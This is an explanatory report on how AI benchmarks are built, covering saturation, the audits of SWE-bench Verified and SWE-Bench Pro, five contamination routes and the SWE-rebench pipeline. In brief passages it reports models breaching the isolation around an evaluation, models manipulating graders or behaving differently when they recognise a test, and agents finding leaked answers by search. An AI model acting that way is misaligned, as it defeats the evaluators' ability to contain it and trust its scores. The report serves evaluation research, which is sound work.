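# Automated construction of AI benchmarks: fresh test sets, contamination control and reproducibility

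## What a benchmark pipeline does and why test sets wear out

An AI benchmark is a set of test items with a grader and rules for running them. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to score and compare AI models. For a long time, experts made them largely by hand, writing or collecting questions, checking the answers and publishing both. This is slow, and the test sets become less useful over time. Published answers end up in the text used to train new models, and after a while the best models all score about the same. Developers have therefore turned to pipelines, which are chains of software and language models that find or write new items with little human labour. Whether a pipeline helps depends on what went wrong with the old test set. The problems with one coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, are unusually well documented.

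### One item from start to finish

SWE-bench Verified gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and asks for a code change that fixes the bug. One of its 500 items, which appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django checked usernames against a pattern ending in `$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of a string but also just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The fix replaces `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the string.

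The *item* consists of the bug report, Django's code before the fix, and whatever is needed to grade a response. The *reference answer* is the answer, patch or outcome that the benchmark treats as correct. Here it is the patch that Django's maintainers accepted, which coders often call the gold patch. The *grader* decides whether a response is correct. This benchmark uses a test suite, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes its two parts: some tests fail on the old code and must pass after the change, while others passed before and must still pass. The model has no access to the tests. The grader does not compare the model's patch with the reference answer, so any patch that passes every test counts as correct.

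The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools and limits and runs the loop. The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark independently, and its *SWE-bench Verified* describes a bare Linux container with no network access. Epoch AI's harness also deletes the part of the project's version history that follows the bug report, because a model could otherwise look up the human fix there.

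A model's *training cutoff* is the date at which its training data ends, according to its developer. SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and drew on bugs that people had already fixed, so a model with a later cutoff may well have read the Django patch. That would be *contamination*, which means that information about the answers reaches a model by a route other than the ability under test. Training text is one of five such routes. There is direct evidence of contamination in this case, because when OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the item's identification code and no other information about the task, the model produced the new pattern, the file and the line numbers of the change. *Saturation* is a separate problem, in which top models score so close together that a benchmark no longer distinguishes them. If every leading model fixes the Django bug and nearly all the others, the scores may be accurate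 and still not help anyone choose between the models.

### The stages that pipelines share

Every pipeline starts with a source: the history of a software project, recent news, a scientific paper, or a template that a program can fill with new values. It then drafts the test item. SWE-bench needs little drafting because the bug report already exists. Where there is no existing question, a language model, called the *designer model*, can write one. The pipeline then needs a reference answer. A fixed bug already has one, but the answer to a newly written question has to come from the source document, a calculation or another model. An error in the reference answer makes the grader mark good responses wrong.

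Filtering comes next, and it used to take most of the human labour. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and kept 500. A filter that needs less human labour is an *answerer panel*, a group of models that attempt each item to help identify those that look broken, trivial or ambiguous. The developers then freeze the set. A frozen, dated version is an *edition*. The developers of a *live benchmark* replace or add items on a schedule, as SWE-rebench's do with new coding tasks.

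The last step is to run the models and report their scores along with the harness settings, which can change a score even when the test items stay the same. In Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark that OpenAI later recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, the first set of results gives GPT-5 a score of 23.3%, while the leaderboard further down gives the same model 41.78% at its "High" setting. The items were the same, but the leaderboard mixes runs with a capped budget and at most 50 turns with runs that had no cost cap and up to 250 turns.

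### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench, which took its items from 12 Python projects. OpenAI had found that some of the original items had overly specific tests, descriptions that were too vague, or tests that failed only because of the operating system or Python version. Developers routinely reported scores on the screened set when they launched models. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the items.

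Its auditors examined the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem separately, and another team re-checked any flaw they reported. The auditors found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details of the reference answer that a correct solution doesn't need. One item, from the code checker Pylint, involves adding support for Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name crashes before the grader examines it. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, an item from the mathematics library SymPy came from a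 code change that fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited problems. OpenAI picked them because a strong model kept failing on them, so they were more likely than the rest to have bad tests. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, and that is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362. Even at that minimum, only about 84% of the problems had no known flaws, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, which left very little room for honest improvement.

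Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-item test. One of them, another Django item, has tests that require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, and its solution included it. The two faults combine here, because requiring an unguessable name is unfair to a model that works from the description and tests the memory of a model that has read the release notes.

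To test how far this memorisation went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each item, GPT-5 received the identification code, the description, the reference answer and the tests. It then had 15 turns to draw details out of the target model, and it could change the instructions, the question and even the opening words of the target's reply in response to earlier turns. After every turn, a judge model labelled how much new, task-specific information the target had revealed, from "none" to "strong". Another judge checked the strong cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away, and people reviewed the transcripts that OpenAI published.

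All three target models reproduced parts of reference answers or descriptions for certain items, but some of the published examples are more convincing than others. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing, and replied with the exact condition from the real fix. But a competent programmer might well write that line from the hint alone, and the model placed it a few lines too early. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted several lines of code, including a comment, from the astronomy library Astropy. The real fix *deleted* those lines, so they were already in the public code, and quoting them is better evidence that the model remembered the project than that it remembered the answer. The Gemini example from the start of this section is much stronger evidence, because an identification code contains no hint of what the bug was. The audit establishes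 that contamination affected models from all three companies, but OpenAI did not report what share of the 500 items the models could recall or, apart from the 31 suspicious passes, how much recall added to their scores.

### What happened to the replacement

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro. The choice looked sensible because Scale AI had designed SWE-Bench Pro to limit leakage and vague items. It has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public. The public tasks come from projects under strong copyleft licences such as the GPL, which Scale Labs expected to deter companies from training on the code. Another 858 tasks stay hidden, and 276 come from 18 private codebases that belong to startups. Scripts collected the code changes, engineers built a working environment for each project, and human experts wrote the problem statements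 and lists of requirements and checked the tests. When OpenAI ran its interrogation on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases of recall than on SWE-bench Verified, and no complete patch reproduced word for word. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also switched its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The first serious public doubts about SWE-Bench Pro came in May 2026 from Datacurve, a company that builds coding benchmarks. Datacurve reported that the benchmark's graders produced 8% false positives (wrong solutions accepted) and 25% false negatives (right solutions rejected). VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* combined these into a 32% error rate. That figure holds only if both percentages are shares of all the trials Datacurve reviewed. If the 8% is a share of wrong solutions and the 25% a share of right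 ones, the overall error rate must lie between the two. Datacurve also had a product to promote, since it released the audit with the launch of its own benchmark, DeepSWE. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks written from scratch, with hand-written graders that check what the code does instead of how it does it.

OpenAI's own audit, which followed in July 2026, is harder to attribute to rivalry because it went against the company's earlier advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final call; this review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five experienced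 engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

Two of the four kinds of flaw were already familiar: tests that enforce unstated details, and descriptions that omit what the tests require. The third was prompts that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour, and the fourth was tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers and agents differed most on weak tests, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

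The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. Weak tests could account for much of that, and lucky guesses or memorization for the rest. Looser limits on turns and cost probably also contributed to the rise.

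OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming a successor and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects that OpenAI published its finding on SWE-Bench Pro but not the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot drop the broken tasks and recompute the scores. The complaint is fair, because a list of some 250 task numbers might have kept the rest of the set usable.

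By November 2026, OpenAI was featuring another benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, in the launch of its GPT-6.2 models (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). The coding-agent company Cognition had released it only weeks before. For the first version, maintainers of open-source projects wrote the criteria for deciding whether a change was good enough to merge, and the new version builds on that method. Cognition says in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) that coding benchmarks saturate quickly. In its own figures, six models that had scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on version 1.1 spread out between 23.9% and 45.5% on version 2.0. The harder items had better *discrimination*, meaning that they better separated stronger models from weaker ones.

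### Saturation across sixty benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines how common this kind of wear is and what slows it down, using 60 text-based benchmarks. Twenty-three researchers recorded the age, size, format and origin of each. The paper defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. It uses "stagnation" for any case in which the top models are indistinguishable, whatever their scores.

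Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise one would expect in that gap. For a score *s* on a test of *n* items, the calculation runs:

- standard error of a score: SE(*s*) ≈ √(*s*(1 − *s*) / √*n*)
- noise in the gap: SE(gap) = √(SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²)
- relative gap: *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE(gap)
- saturation index: exp(−*R*²)

The index runs from 0 to 1, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high. For example, on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best scored 98.2%, a gap of one point. The noise is 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation.

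By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Saturation was common even among newer benchmarks, affecting 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those older than five years, a difference that is not statistically significant. The four benchmarks with private test data did no better than the 56 public ones. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation longer than others of comparable age, and some, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, still distinguished between models after years of exposure. In a joint statistical model, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation.

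The "nearly half" figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on how the noise is calculated. A textbook standard error would divide by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of *n*, a defensible choice that keeps a few enormous benchmarks from looking unsaturated merely because of their size. Using the full 500 for MATH-500 instead reduces the noise to 0.7 points and the index from 0.92 to 0.14, which the study's scale labels low. Akhtar and colleagues report that only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of five bands under this change, although their order hardly moves (a rank correlation of 0.92). The study is therefore more reliable for comparing how worn benchmarks are than for counting how many are worn out. The advantage of large test sets also partly results from the formula itself, because it includes *n*.

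The result on expert curation also deserves less weight, because benchmark age differed markedly by curation method, with crowdsourced sets older on average. The paper treats age as a confounder here. Wholly synthetic benchmarks have shown low saturation so far, but they are also recent, and nobody can yet tell whether they will last.

These results fit poorly with the common view that test sets wear out mainly because their answers leak. If that were so, hiding the answers should keep a test set useful for longer, and in this sample it did not. Four private benchmarks are too few to rule out even a large benefit, but LiveBench offers similar evidence. Its developers refresh it regularly to limit contamination, yet its index was 0.99, with the leading models clustered around 79%. Under the study's definition, this means that progress on the benchmark has stagnated, not that models have mastered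 it. The index measures only how close the top scores are to each other and can't show whether leaked answers inflated them. Leaks could raise every model's score equally and leave the gaps unchanged, or raise the score of one company's model and widen them.

The study therefore shows that a benchmark can stop being useful without leakage, but not that leakage is harmless. Models may have mastered the task, or the test may have too few items to resolve small differences. Developers may also have spent years tuning their models to a fixed format, which they can do without seeing the hidden answers. Broken tasks are another cause, and OpenAI gave up SWE-Bench Pro because of them after finding that it leaked much less than its predecessor. Fresh items protect against old answers in the training data, but if the same process drafts and filters them, they will have the same share of bad tests.

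## How contamination reaches a score and what blocks each route

Keeping test answers out of the training data blocks only some contamination. A model may also have read an item's source document, learned the outcome the item asks it to predict, or looked up the answer during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts these routes into five types, ordered so that the main remedy for each type does not block the next. A developer who has taken one precaution can therefore see which routes are still open.

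A made-up example, adapted from one by Angulo and colleagues, helps distinguish the types. A hospital team writes 500 questions from published case reports, which are journal articles about individual patients. Each question describes a patient and asks which gene caused the illness. The team wants to measure how well a model reasons from symptoms to a gene, and it keeps the questions and answers on its own computers. If the team wanted to test knowledge of the medical literature instead, a model could remember the reports and its score would still be valid, so Angulo and colleagues would not call this contamination.

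### The item itself

*Direct* contamination occurs when the items and their answers are in the training data. It would happen here if the team put its questions on a public website and a crawler collected them. Paraphrased and translated copies count too. Angulo and colleagues classify an exposure as direct if holding the benchmark back would have prevented it.

For test sets that are already public, model developers mostly rely on filtering. An n-gram filter removes any training document that shares a run of *n* consecutive words with a test item, and OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. Suppose one of the hospital's questions begins "A girl aged six has seizures, pale skin and a persistent musty smell." This sentence has 13 words, so the filter removes any web page that repeats it. But a student might write on a forum, "Six-year-old female with fair complexion, a mousy odour and repeated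 fits", and then name the gene. The post reveals the answer but shares no two consecutive words with the question. A filter with a shorter run would still miss the post, and would remove a lot of harmless text. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that can remain after developers delete the exact questions, including discussions, fragments of solutions and training samples distilled from other models.

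A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark developers put in their files so that others can find the files and leave them out of training. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, uses one. The method works only if model developers cooperate, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*. It also fails when someone copies a question without the string, as the student on the forum would. Some developers may not depend on canaries. A commenter quoted in the blog post *reasons to care about canary strings*, who claims direct knowledge of Gemini, writes that Google filters out text containing benchmark questions whether or not a canary is present.

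Crawlers that collect an encrypted test set get only scrambled text. Encryption protects the questions only while the key stays secret, and anyone who runs the test has to decrypt them first. Developers can also publish the questions and withhold the answers, but Chen and colleagues note that researchers then depend on a central evaluator and cannot study errors in detail.

A private question bank goes further, because nobody outside sees the questions until a test begins. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a bank of about 220,000 questions in Chinese. The bank started with 78,009 questions from university coursework and exams, each checked by two graduate students, and a language model then made variants. For example, it turned a multiple-choice question with four options into four fill-in-the-blank questions. Each evaluation draws 1,000 questions at random, about 100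 from each of ten disciplines, and the server removes the answers before sending the questions.

Testing can leak questions, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question. Angulo and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. Random sampling limits this exposure. A company that recorded three full runs of one model would hold about 3,000 questions, or 1.4% of the bank of 220,000. According to the project's website, LLMEval, models from the same institution also receive different questions each time. The company might still have seen close variants of later questions, because the bank was built from far fewer originals.

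To check for leaks, Zhang and colleagues had six models fill in missing parts of questions, on the theory that a model succeeds more often with text it has seen before. The models succeeded 494 times in total on the private question bank, compared with 656 and 743 times on two public sets of Chinese exam questions. This suggests that the private questions had leaked less, but the difference was not consistent. The total for a public set in English was only 509, and OpenAI's o3-mini filled in more of the private questions than of any public set. Models can also guess some missing words from context, so the counts do not measure memory alone. The bank is no longer private, because Zhang and colleagues have released all 220,000 questions so that others can reproduce their work.

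### The source document and the later outcome

The case reports behind the hospital's questions are on the web, and a model trained on them can recognise the patient and recall the gene. Angulo and colleagues call this *derivative* contamination. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent it, because the set was already contaminated when the team wrote it. An overlap filter is little help either, because the team described the cases in its own words. The problem is common in medicine, law and cybersecurity, where someone usually has to document the facts publicly before anyone can write a test item about them.

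A team building a medical benchmark can limit contamination by controlling where its items come from. It could use unpublished patient records, or write questions that require a model to combine evidence from several documents because no single one contains the answer. However, outsiders cannot check reference answers against unpublished records.

A third route, *temporal* contamination, can remain open even when the sources are clean. Suppose the team writes a question from its own unpublished 2019 notes on a family with an unexplained illness. The question gives the evidence available at the time and asks the model to predict the gene responsible. In 2024, researchers elsewhere identify the gene and publish their result. A model with a 2025 training cutoff can then recall the gene instead of predicting it. Control over sources doesn't prevent this because the notes were written before the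 answer was known.

To keep answers out of a model's training data, a benchmark team would need questions that nobody had answered by the model's training cutoff. But outsiders usually cannot verify the cutoffs that developers report. Training after the main run can also add newer facts, so a single cutoff date may not cover everything the model has learned.

### The pattern, and soft contamination

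Suppose the team now asks only about genes discovered last month. Its questions may still follow the format of thousands of exam questions that the model was trained on: an age, a sex, a few symptoms and one telling clue. The model might name a gene of the kind that usually goes with that clue and ignore the other evidence. Angulo and colleagues call this *distributional* contamination. Using recent discoveries does not prevent it, because the questions still follow a familiar pattern.

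A recommended check is to change details that should not affect the answer, such as names, numbers or an irrelevant sentence, and compare the model's scores on the original and changed questions. The evaluator should choose the changes before scoring and report the difference with its margin of error. A drop larger than chance would explain is evidence, though not proof, that the model relied on patterns in the original questions.

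*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on this route. *Soft contamination* is the paper's name for training on examples that match a test item in content but not in wording. One example uses a test item from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that `[1, [2, 3]]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`, and the reference answer uses a stack. A training document contains a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. A model that learns from this document can solve the test item, even though the two texts share few words.

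Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such pairs in the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They searched everything from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the text from the first stage, about 260 gigabytes in all. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. A language model then judged the closest matches to each test item. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate in the data, as did 75.9% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder set from programming contests.

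Counting problems with "at least one" duplicate can overstate contamination, because the judge examines up to 100 matches per problem in each of five datasets. In a check against 190 hand-labelled pairs, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, which could produce several false positives per problem. A stronger model therefore re-checked the flagged pairs. The conclusion for MBPP seems to hold despite these errors, since about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates.

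Published filters caught few of these pairs. The 13-word filter from GPT-3 removed 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of either set, and all of them together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how duplicates affect a score by training Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of long mystery stories with questions. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as high as on the half used for the rewrites. Training on texts that were only similar to MuSR items made little difference.

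Another experiment aimed for a more realistic level of contamination. The estimate from the MBPP search was that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. The experiment therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR items, four for each of 125 originals. After ten passes through this data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 percentage points higher than their counterparts trained on clean data on the other 125 items, which they had not seen in any form. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

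Four rewrites per item is a less realistic dose than it sounds, because with 125 items the rewrites made up 5% of the training set. The rate also comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises resemble much ordinary code, while the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. In the earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning that Olmo 3 learned from, and a better teacher model produced larger gains, so some of the improvement may come from imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

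The effect also varied between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rewritten items hardly helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Accuracy rose by 7.2 points on the unseen half of MBPP and by 11.7 on HumanEval, a separate set of Python problems. That looks more like a real improvement at Python than familiarity with one test. MuSR is the clearest case of gains confined to one benchmark, but the comparison is weak even there, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the separate detective test and had little ability there to build on.

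The results on unseen items matter most to anyone who writes new questions. If practice on one half of a benchmark can raise scores on the other half by ten points or more, a new item in an old format may have lost some of its value before anyone publishes it. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend refreshing benchmarks or drawing items at random from a growing pool. This makes individual items harder to duplicate, but their MuSR results indicate that models would still benefit from practice on the format. To detect that benefit, they also suggest that evaluators report results on a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance, and treat a gain on only one of the two as a warning.

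### Answers acquired during the run

None of the remedies described so far covers a model that looks up the answer during the test. The hospital team could write a question in the morning, in an unfamiliar format, about a gene unknown the day before, and a model with web access could still find the answer if it appeared online by evening. Answers may also be left in the test environment, as in the version history that Epoch AI's harness deletes from its coding tasks. Angulo and colleagues call this *acquired* contamination. A benchmark's developers cannot rule it out in advance because it depends on what a particular model did with particular tools in one run. Angulo and colleagues therefore designed their disclosure form to accompany each published score rather than the benchmark.

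*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on medical benchmarks. Deep research agents run many web searches, read the pages and write an answer. Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a public set based on US medical licensing exams. Another agent, Valyu, visited no such pages, apparently because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. But Valyu's rate was 78% on PubMedQA, which takes its questions from PubMed articles. The hospital's set would be exposed in the same way, because an agent could find the case reports online, though not the questions.

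The effect on scores was much smaller than these rates suggest. On the same 100 MedQA questions, Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so it could already answer nearly all the questions whose answers it found. Wang and colleagues looked more closely at Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose steps they could all inspect. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent retrieved explicit answers to about 24% of the questions. It scored 87.3% overall and about 85% when those questions are left out. With search turned off, it scored 72.5%. Unless the detector missed many leaks, most of the benefit of searching came from useful information rather than leaked answers. Across the six benchmarks in the main study, Wang and colleagues estimated that leaked answers inflated scores by 4% or less.

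The simplest control is to cut off agents' network access, but then nobody can test how well they search. Wang and colleagues suggest giving all agents the same closed collection of documents to search. For the hospital's questions, that collection would have to leave out the original case reports, or agents could look them up.

Evaluators can also review transcripts, which record an agent's searches, page visits and tool calls. Reviewers need to check whether the agent saw the answer, because web addresses alone don't show this. Tongyi's searches often brought up sites associated with a benchmark, but on two of the six benchmarks it did worse on those questions than on the rest. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a better review process found nine more unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Marking them wrong lowered the model's best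 single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

Both controls depend on the model staying inside its test environment. Angulo and colleagues report that models breached the isolation around an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. They recommend monitoring the boundary from outside, because a record made inside the environment cannot show that the boundary held.

### How well the five types hold up

Angulo and colleagues' central claim is that a private, held-out test set blocks only the direct route. They are right about what such a test set can guarantee. The hospital can keep its questions private, but the case reports, the later discoveries and the familiar exam format will remain in training data, and an agent will still be able to search for the reports.

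The claim is too strong as a statement about how much contamination occurs. Nobody can search for the text of a question that has never been online, so secrecy prevents the kind of leak that Wang and colleagues found on MedQA. Secrecy also makes it harder for model developers to produce practice material that closely imitates the items, such as the rewritten MuSR stories. But even the direct route stays closed only while the questions remain secret, and their owners may have good reasons to publish them, as the release of the LLMEval-Fair bank illustrates.

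Angulo and colleagues also argue that the five types are exhaustive. Information about an answer must reach a model either during the run or through training, and in training it must concern the item itself, the evidence behind it, the event that later settled it, or the wider population of similar items. The division looks complete, partly because they define contamination to fit it. They exclude models that manipulate the grader and models that behave differently because they recognise a test, reasoning that neither case involves information about the answer. They acknowledge this limit and do not claim to cover every future failure.

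Overlap between the types is a bigger problem than gaps. The list-flattening function in Olmo 3's training data has the same content as one MBPP test item, which suggests direct contamination. But there is no sign that anyone copied it from MBPP, and holding MBPP back would not have kept out a function written independently. Angulo and colleagues class soft contamination as distributional, even though they define that type as information about no single item. Their scheme can therefore cover every case but still leave some cases fitting more than one type. For a developer choosing a precaution, a better guide is whether holding the benchmark back would have helped.

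The categories have also proved hard to apply. Two outside coders read 29 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and recorded how well each one addressed each type. Their agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.33 across the five types, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.00 for the derivative and distributional types, mainly because the documents rarely mentioned them. For acquired contamination, the coders often disagreed about whether the type applied, for example when a model had no web access but could use other tools. Angulo and colleagues have since written firmer rules but have not yet tested them.

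### Test data that models cannot learn from

Private test sets are hard for outsiders to check, and live benchmarks make it hard to compare scores over several years. In *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) instead propose publishing the questions in a form that a model can answer but cannot learn from. Their position paper sets out a design but does not test a finished benchmark.

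The design relies on the fact that standard training needs the text of a question, while a model can begin an answer from stored results of processing that text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value, and uses them to draw on the earlier text when it processes later tokens. Software normally caches the keys and values to avoid computing them again. To begin an answer, the model needs only this cache and the last token's internal state at the next-to-last layer. Al-Lawati and colleagues would therefore publish these and the reference answer, but not the text of the question.

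They set three requirements:

- **Irreversibility:** recovering the original text must be impractical or too expensive.
- **Equivalence:** a model must give roughly the same output from the cached data as from the text.
- **Interoperability:** evaluators must be able to convert the data for use with other models.

Interoperability is necessary because one model cannot use a cache from another. Benchmark developers would encode the questions with a widely used "anchor" model, and evaluators would compute a mapping from its internal representations to those of the model under test. This may work, since earlier research found that separately trained networks often develop similar representations. But errors could build up over a long answer, and models that resemble the anchor would gain an unfair advantage if the mapping worked better for them.

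Irreversibility may be harder to achieve. Researchers have reconstructed text from caches, although Al-Lawati and colleagues report that this works much less well on many newer model designs. A simpler attack may be a greater threat. If a model behaves as though it has read the question, someone can ask it to repeat the question. A developer might not need the text, because it could adapt the training software to teach a model the published answers directly from the cached states. The paper's definition of "unlearnable" covers only current standard training methods. The format would therefore do more to prevent accidental contamination by web crawlers than to prevent deliberate cheating.

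Storage is a smaller obstacle. A cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 gigabytes with the Llama 2 7B model, but Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes with little effect on performance. The format suits single questions with separate answers, but not long conversations or agent tasks such as those in SWE-bench, where each action changes what the model sees next. It also would not protect the hospital's test, because a model that had read the case reports could still recognise the patients.

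## Collecting new tasks from dated public sources

A benchmark can also limit contamination without hiding anything, by using problems that people solved only after a model's training cutoff. Software is a convenient source because GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, records the date of every bug report and fix, and fixes often come with tests. A pipeline can therefore use the bug report as the question, the fix as the reference answer and the tests as the grader. The hard parts are getting someone else's old code to run and making sure that the tests check a solution fairly against the bug report.

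### From 450,000 code changes to 294 tasks

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of this kind that needs no human work on individual tasks. It collects pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code and often name the issue (a bug report or feature request) they resolve. The team, from the cloud company Nebius, downloaded about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues from before May 2025. They came from more than 30,000 permissively licensed projects that are over 75% Python.

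Simple rules cut these to about 153,400 candidates. The issue must be resolved and have a description longer than ten characters. The project must have accepted the change, which must be linked to only one issue and touch 1 to 15 files. The change must add or modify both tests and other code, because the tests will become the grader. The pipeline then installs each project and runs those tests, which leaves 21,336 verified tasks (14% of the candidates) from 3,468 projects.

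Many of these tasks are years old and are mainly used to train models. For the benchmark, Badertdinov and colleagues selected 294 tasks from 169 projects. Each issue must date from 2025, be in English and contain 16 to 1,000 words. The fix can change at most three files, contain at most 500 words and make at most 50 failing tests pass. They also removed tasks that a language model rated as difficult and tasks whose tests crash before the fix because they refer to something that doesn't exist yet. Only the date rule protects against contamination. The limits on size and difficulty make the benchmark easier, which suited the models of early 2025 but leaves later models less room to improve their scores.

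### Getting old code to run

Each candidate task needs an environment with suitable versions of Python and every library the project uses. SWE-rebench groups tasks by project version and uses a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to draft installation recipes. The model picks the files likely to contain instructions, such as the README, from a list of the project's files. It then uses them to write a recipe in a fixed format, with the Python version, the packages to install and the test command. In one published example, for an extension to the code checker Flake8, the model chose Python 3.9 as a safe version in the middle of the supported range and added the testing tool pytest, which was missing from the project's own list of dependencies. The pipeline drafts up to three recipes per task, and when one fails, the model revises it using the error log.

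This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of projects, so the benchmark favours projects that are easy to install. In a trial on 18 SWE-bench tasks with known setups, three recipes per task yielded eight working environments and ten recipes yielded nine. An agent that could run commands and see the results also set up eight in a single attempt, but Badertdinov and colleagues kept the recipe method because the agent needed far more computing power.

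A working environment is not enough, because the tests must also detect the problem. The pipeline separates each pull request into its tests and its fix, runs the tests on the old code, applies the fix and runs them again. A valid task meets three conditions:

- At least one test fails before the fix.
- Every test that failed before the fix passes after it.
- Every test that passed before the fix still passes after it.

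These conditions show that the tests respond to the fix, but not that the issue gives a solver enough information. The sample task in the paper comes from a small library called typedflow. Its issue contains the complaint that "the new syntax doesn't work" and a brief mention of arguments and the lifetime of cache tables. The fix replaces a direct assignment with calls to an existing function, and the only new line in the tests checks that a counter equals 1. The task is valid, but someone unfamiliar with the library could easily fix the wrong thing.

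### What the quality labels are worth

To help users avoid such tasks, the pipeline adds labels for complexity, issue clarity and test correctness. Badertdinov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the human ratings collected for SWE-bench Verified, then compared its labels with the ratings of 413 other examples. Accuracy can mislead here because one class is often much more common than the other. For example, labeling every issue as clear would give an accuracy of about 80%.

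| Label | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner class | Rarer class, and share the model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 81% | 75.8% (313 of 413) | Over an hour's work: 71% |
| Issue clarity | 79% | 79.7% (329 of 413) | Unclear issues: 20% |
| Test correctness | 67% | 56.4% (233 of 413) | Flawed tests: 42% |

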